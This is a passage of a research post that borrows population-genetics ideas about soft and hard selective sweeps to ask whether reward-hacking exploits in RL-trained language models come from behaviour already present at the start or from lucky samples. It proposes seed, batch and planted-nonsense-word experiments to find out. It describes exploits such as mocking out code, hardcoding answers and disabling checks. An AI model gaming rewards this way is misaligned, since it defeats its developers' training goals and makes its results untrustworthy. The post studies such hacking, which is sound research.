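EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment may include an exploit that became accessible in this way. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find an exploit that replaces part of a program with a mock version, but only after fine-tuning on 13 other types and no examples of this one. However, fine-tuning isn't reinforcement learning, and the untrained models may have used the exploit too rarely for the evaluation to detect. A stronger test would reward one exploit while making a second impossible, then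 measure how often each checkpoint uses the second on prompts where it works.

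## How to tell which source an observed takeover came from

A developer who discovers that a trained model hacks usually has one finished run and no record of how often the model hacked before it. That isn't enough to tell whether the exploit was standing variation or effectively new, since both can lead to the same behaviour at the same hack rate. Repeating the run with other random seeds provides more evidence, because the two sources should produce different patterns across runs.

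### Predictions for repeated runs

The policy samples a standing exploit early in every run, so all the runs should begin to hack at similar steps, and the exploit's measured starting frequency should help predict when. Several versions of the exploit are likely to appear early, so they may also become more frequent together.

A policy usually finds an effectively new exploit only through a lucky sample. Most runs should therefore never hack, and the rest should start at widely scattered steps, each reinforcing whichever version it happened to find. A larger batch gives the policy more chances per step, so the number of steps before hacking starts should fall in proportion to the batch size.

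| Observation | Standing exploit | Effectively new exploit, found by luck | Experiments that measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to onset across seeds | Similar | Widely scattered | Wong and colleagues; Deng and colleagues |
| Runs without hacking | Few | Most | Wong and colleagues |
| Measured starting frequency | Helps to predict onset | Too low to measure by counting | Prime Intellect, with one run per word; Deng and colleagues |
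| Versions within one run | Often several | One | Zhao and colleagues and *Countdown-Code*, in trained models only |
| Winning version across seeds | Usually the same | Differs | Wu and Tang, with five seeds per model |
| More rollouts per step | Little effect on the wait | Wait shrinks in proportion | Deng and colleagues, who enlarged the groups as well |

None of these experiments used an exploit known to start out so rare that, at its initial rate, it would be expected to appear less than once per run. The predictions for effectively new exploits therefore remain untested.

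On the standard problems, the LeetCode runs fit the predictions for a standing exploit, and all ten seeds led to hacking. On the easier problems, only six of ten did. If the starting frequency of 0.09% also held there, the unchanged policy would have hacked or tried to hack about 92 times in each 400-step run. Runs without hacking are therefore weak evidence that an exploit was new, because competition from honest solutions can also keep a standing exploit from spreading.

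Researchers can also return to the checkpoint just before the first sampled hack, exclude that rollout from the update and resume training, a test that has no equivalent in wild populations. If the takeover depended on that one lucky sample, it should come much later or not at all. If the exploit was already present as standing variation, the policy will soon sample another hack, and the takeover should start at nearly the same time.

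### How much scatter to expect

Suppose that each sampled exploit multiplies the exploit's odds by e^δ, and that nothing else changes them. With N rollouts per step, the policy waits 1/(N × p0) steps on average for the first sample, e^(−δ) times as long for the next, and so on. While the exploit is rare, these waits add up to an average time to takeover of about

1 / (N × p0 × (1 − e^(−δ))).

The waits vary independently, and each has a standard deviation equal to its average. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of its average, is therefore

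sqrt((1 − e^(−δ)) / (1 + e^(−δ))).

This share is 95% for δ = 3, 22% for δ = 0.1 and 10% for δ = 1/48, the value in the earlier example with 128 rollouts in groups of 8. The starting frequency cancels out, so relative scatter measures how much a single sample matters, not how rare the exploit was. With δ = 1/48, an exploit must be expected to appear nearly 50 times in a run before takeover becomes likely, so an effectively new one would almost never take over. If one does, either single samples have a large effect, in which case onsets should scatter widely, or training on other responses has raised the exploit's probability.

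The effect of batch size on the wait also depends on δ. If training averages the update over the batch, doubling N halves δ. When δ is small, these two changes cancel and the wait stays about the same, but when δ is very large, the wait nearly halves.

The onset of a takeover varies somewhat between runs even for a standing exploit. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, the differences between groups of five LeetCode runs in the work of Deng and colleagues imply that single runs of the same recipe vary by about 40% of the average onset. If the takeover had to wait for one lucky sample, the onset would vary by about 100% of its average. Ten seeds are roughly enough to tell the two sources apart, but three are not.

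Runs that never hack have to stay in the analysis. If the true average wait is 1,000 steps and each run lasts 100, about 10% of the runs will hack, with an average onset near step 49. Averaging only those runs would suggest that the exploit spreads quickly. It is better to include the runs that did not hack and record their onset as later than step 100.

### The dispute over soft sweeps

Counting the versions of an exploit seems the easiest test because it needs only the trained model, but biologists have tried the equivalent test on DNA for two decades and still disagree about the results.

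A sweep from standing variation need not be soft, as Hermisson and Pennings stress in *Why Soft Sweeps from Standing Genetic Variation are More Likely* (2017). The mutation may exist before selection begins and still leave only one line of descent in the sample, as Messer and Petrov explain in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps*. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* claims that this happens in the vast majority of cases.

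In language models too, a single version of a hack at the end of a run is hardly evidence that the hack came from a lucky sample. In *Countdown-Code*, one model hacked almost entirely by disabling the check, although fine-tuning had already made hacking part of the standing variation. The fine-tuning demonstrations may have contained few other hacks, but in Zhao and colleagues' run, too, one opening phrase displaced the others. Finding several versions at the end of a run is some evidence that the supply was ample.

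The number of versions researchers find also depends on when they count. *Soft selective sweeps* simulated two beneficial versions of one DNA site. In an appreciable fraction of the cases where both had reached at least 5% after 30 generations, only one was still common after 60. *Drug Resistance Evolution in HIV in the Late 1990s* examined repeated samples from 118 patients and found that some sweeps hardened over time while others softened. Counting the versions of an exploit when the hack rate reaches 5% and again at 50% would show whether several rose together before one took over.

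The disagreement over detection centres on fruit flies. Garud and colleagues measured how strongly a few haplotypes dominate each stretch of the genome. Their statistic H1 is the sum of the squared haplotype frequencies, and H12 is the same sum after merging the two most common haplotypes. A high H12 suggests a sweep, hard or soft. H2 is H1 without the most common haplotype, and when H12 is high, a high ratio H2/H1 suggests that the sweep was soft. For example, with one haplotype at 90% and ten at 1%, H12 is 0.83 and H2/H1 is about 0.001. With two at 45% and ten at 1%, H12 is still 0.81 but H2/H1 is 0.50. All 50 of the strongest candidate sweeps in a North American population looked soft.

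Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, argue that other histories produce the same values. They simulated the fly population while allowing for uncertainty about its past size and mixing. Simulations without selection gave an H12 at least as high as soft sweeps did more than 53% of the time, and hard sweeps gave an H2/H1 at least as high more than 64% of the time. They also criticised the classifier behind *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*. When its assumed population history was wrong, it correctly identified fewer than 5% of strong hard sweeps and labelled nearly half of them soft.

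Garud, Messer and Petrov (2021), in *Detection of hard and soft selective sweeps from Drosophila melanogaster*, reanalysed the fly data under a wider range of population histories and stood by their result. They point out that the 50 candidates include three genes where other experiments had already established soft sweeps. This is good evidence that soft sweeps occur in flies and that the statistics can find them, but it doesn't show how many of the other 47 candidates are false. *Soft selective sweeps* replies that extreme values occur in any distribution, so researchers first need a model of what the genome would look like without sweeps.

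Very soft sweeps can also escape detection. Romero, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Haplotype and diversity signatures of ultra-soft selective sweeps in HIV-1*, studied ten people whose virus evolved resistance to an antibody. In eight of them, the usual genetic traces of a sweep were nearly absent. Simulations suggested that the resistance mutations had spread from at least 20 genetic backgrounds in most of these cases. An eleventh person's virus had much the same haplotype pattern, even though it was already resistant before treatment and did not need to adapt.

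Researchers who train language models can avoid much of this dispute. They can save every rollout, whereas biologists rarely have complete records of past populations. They can also create cases of reward hacking whose source they know, by planting exploits at known frequencies. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* objects that the human-genome classifier had no such cases and was trained only on simulations, because nobody has real stretches of DNA with a known history.

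### Very large populations and very large runs

Even perfect records would not always separate the two sources. In *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010) studied insecticide resistance in the fruit-fly gene *Ace*. Within about 50 years of the insecticides' first use, resistance mutations had arisen on several haplotypes, and one version of the gene had accumulated three of them. Karasov and colleagues concluded that the effective population was at least 100 times larger than biologists had assumed. In a population that large, nearly every possible change to a single DNA letter exists at any given time, so it matters little whether a successful copy arose just before or just after spraying began.

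Their simulations suggest that chains of mutations also become easier to evolve. In large populations, the version with three mutations usually evolved without its one- and two-mutation precursors ever taking over.

Very large training runs should blur the distinction in the same way, because an exploit that is effectively new in a small run can turn up many times in a large one. Nearly every exploit simple enough to matter should then show the pattern of standing variation, and it becomes more useful to ask how fast the exploit grows.

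Consistent timing doesn't prove that a variant was present beforehand. Feder and colleagues describe 20 HIV patients on a single early drug. In 16 of them, one resistance mutation passed 50% of the virus population within four weeks, although it reduces the virus's fitness without the drug and was probably not common before treatment. The consistent timing shows that resistance mutations were in ample supply, but in HIV that supply can come from new mutations as well as existing ones. For a language model, we need to measure the hack's frequency at step zero to tell whether the supply already existed.

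### Where the comparison fails

Reinforcement learning updates a single set of weights rather than a population of individuals with ancestors. A sampled hack has no offspring, and each later hack is a fresh draw from the updated policy. In this respect p0 is more like a mutation rate than a stock of existing copies. The definition of a soft sweep depends on common descent, so it has no exact counterpart here, which weakens any inference from the number of versions to the number of origins. The predictions about timing still hold, because they depend only on how often the policy samples the exploit and how much each sample changes the policy.

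Softmax probabilities also never reach zero, so a run without hacking may only have been too short to sample the exploit. The share of such runs is therefore uninformative about an exploit unless researchers also report the number of rollouts. Larger batches should still shorten the wait for the first sample.

The most damaging difference from genetics is that one update changes the probability of many responses. If training on honest solutions steadily makes an exploit more likely, an effectively new exploit could take over at nearly the same step in every seed. Consistent onsets would then wrongly suggest standing variation. Transfer can also make several versions of an exploit more likely after the policy has sampled only one. Genetics has a partial parallel, in which gene conversion copies a single new mutation onto another haplotype during the sweep. *Allelic gene conversion softens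 selective sweeps* calls this a pseudo soft-sweep.

Messer and Petrov suggest recognizing false soft sweeps by how rare the variants are. Variants that split off during a hard sweep start late and should stay rare, and in their example the original haplotype is about 50 times as common as its first variant. This check would be unreliable for exploits, because a single update can immediately make a related version more common. Comparing onset with starting frequency still works for exploits. If nearly every seed leads to hacking with an exploit expected 0.03 times per run, something other than luck must have made it more common, and sampling intermediate checkpoints could show when.

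Finally, the answer depends on what researchers count as one exploit. Biologists have a milder form of this problem. According to Messer and Petrov, the stretch of DNA that counts as one location can range from a single letter to a whole genome, and the same sweep can look hard in one sample and soft in another. Suppose that hardcoding starts in 0.2% of rollouts, split equally among ten versions. In 2,000 rollouts, the unchanged policy would on average hardcode about four times but use any given version only 0.4 times. Hardcoding as a category would then count as standing variation, even though each version would be closer to new. Counts of versions are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition of a version. This choice has less effect on when hacking as a whole appears to begin if a program defines a hack, for instance as a response that passes the visible test and fails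 a secure one.

### An experiment with known starting frequencies

A decisive experiment would vary only an exploit's starting frequency. Prime Intellect's six words also differed in how well they suited a forest story. Changing the share of hacks in fine-tuning data can vary the starting frequency, but it can also change how well a model solves the task.

A nonsense word would avoid both problems. Researchers could fine-tune a small model to end each short answer with one of ten single-token nonsense words, in roughly equal proportions, and then reward one of the words. Before each run, they would choose a constant to subtract from that word's logit and keep it fixed throughout training. Once the word is rare, each further subtraction of 2.3 makes it about ten times rarer. Every run would thus start from the same weights and use the same prompts and rewarded word. Researchers could also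 read the word's probability at the end of any answer directly from the model's output, instead of estimating it from a few occurrences.

The table shows what to expect from the unchanged policy in runs of 200 steps.

| Starting frequency | Expected samples, 128 rollouts per step | Chance of at least one | Expected samples, 1,024 rollouts per step | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 256 | nearly 100% | 2,048 | nearly 100% |
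| 0.1% | 26 | nearly 100% | 205 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 2.6 | 92% | 20 | nearly 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.26 | 23% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 0.0001% | 0.026 | 2.5% | 0.20 | 19% |

Forty seeds for each combination would take 400 runs. That is somewhat more than the 325 runs of Deng and colleagues, but these would use a small model and much shorter responses. At the lowest frequency, about one of the 40 small-batch runs should sample the word, compared with about seven of the 40 large-batch runs. Each group should contain eight rollouts at both batch sizes, so that only the number of groups changes.

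Comparing runs at the two highest frequencies, 1% and 0.1%, would test the growth laws. The wait before onset at 0.1% should be about 1.5 times as long as at 1% under the natural gradient, 3.2 times as long with standardized rewards in very large groups, and 9.4 times as long under the plain gradient. Groups of eight should behave much like the plain gradient. Some of these runs may need more than 200 steps to reach onset.

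Runs at the lowest starting frequencies would test whether takeover depends on luck. The learning rate has to be high enough for a single hit to raise the word's odds considerably even in the large batch, or a rare word would fail to spread even after the policy had sampled it. Pilot runs could check this. If takeover depends on luck, the share of runs that hack should follow the probabilities in the table, with a few failures after a hit, and takeovers should begin at widely different steps. If the rarest word took over in most seeds at similar steps, its probability must have risen before the policy first sampled it, and starting frequency would be a poor guide to rare exploits.

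The nine unrewarded words would serve as controls, showing how far a word's probability drifts without the word being rewarded itself. Further runs would reward two equally common words to test how often both rise together and whether both last.

Transfer could be stronger for a word made rare by a fixed subtraction than for a naturally rare exploit, because the model may still draw on what it learned when the word was common. Producing a single closing word also involves far fewer choices than writing a working code exploit. Repeating the experiment with two or three nonsense words in a row would show whether the results hold when the policy has to get several choices right before it receives any reward.
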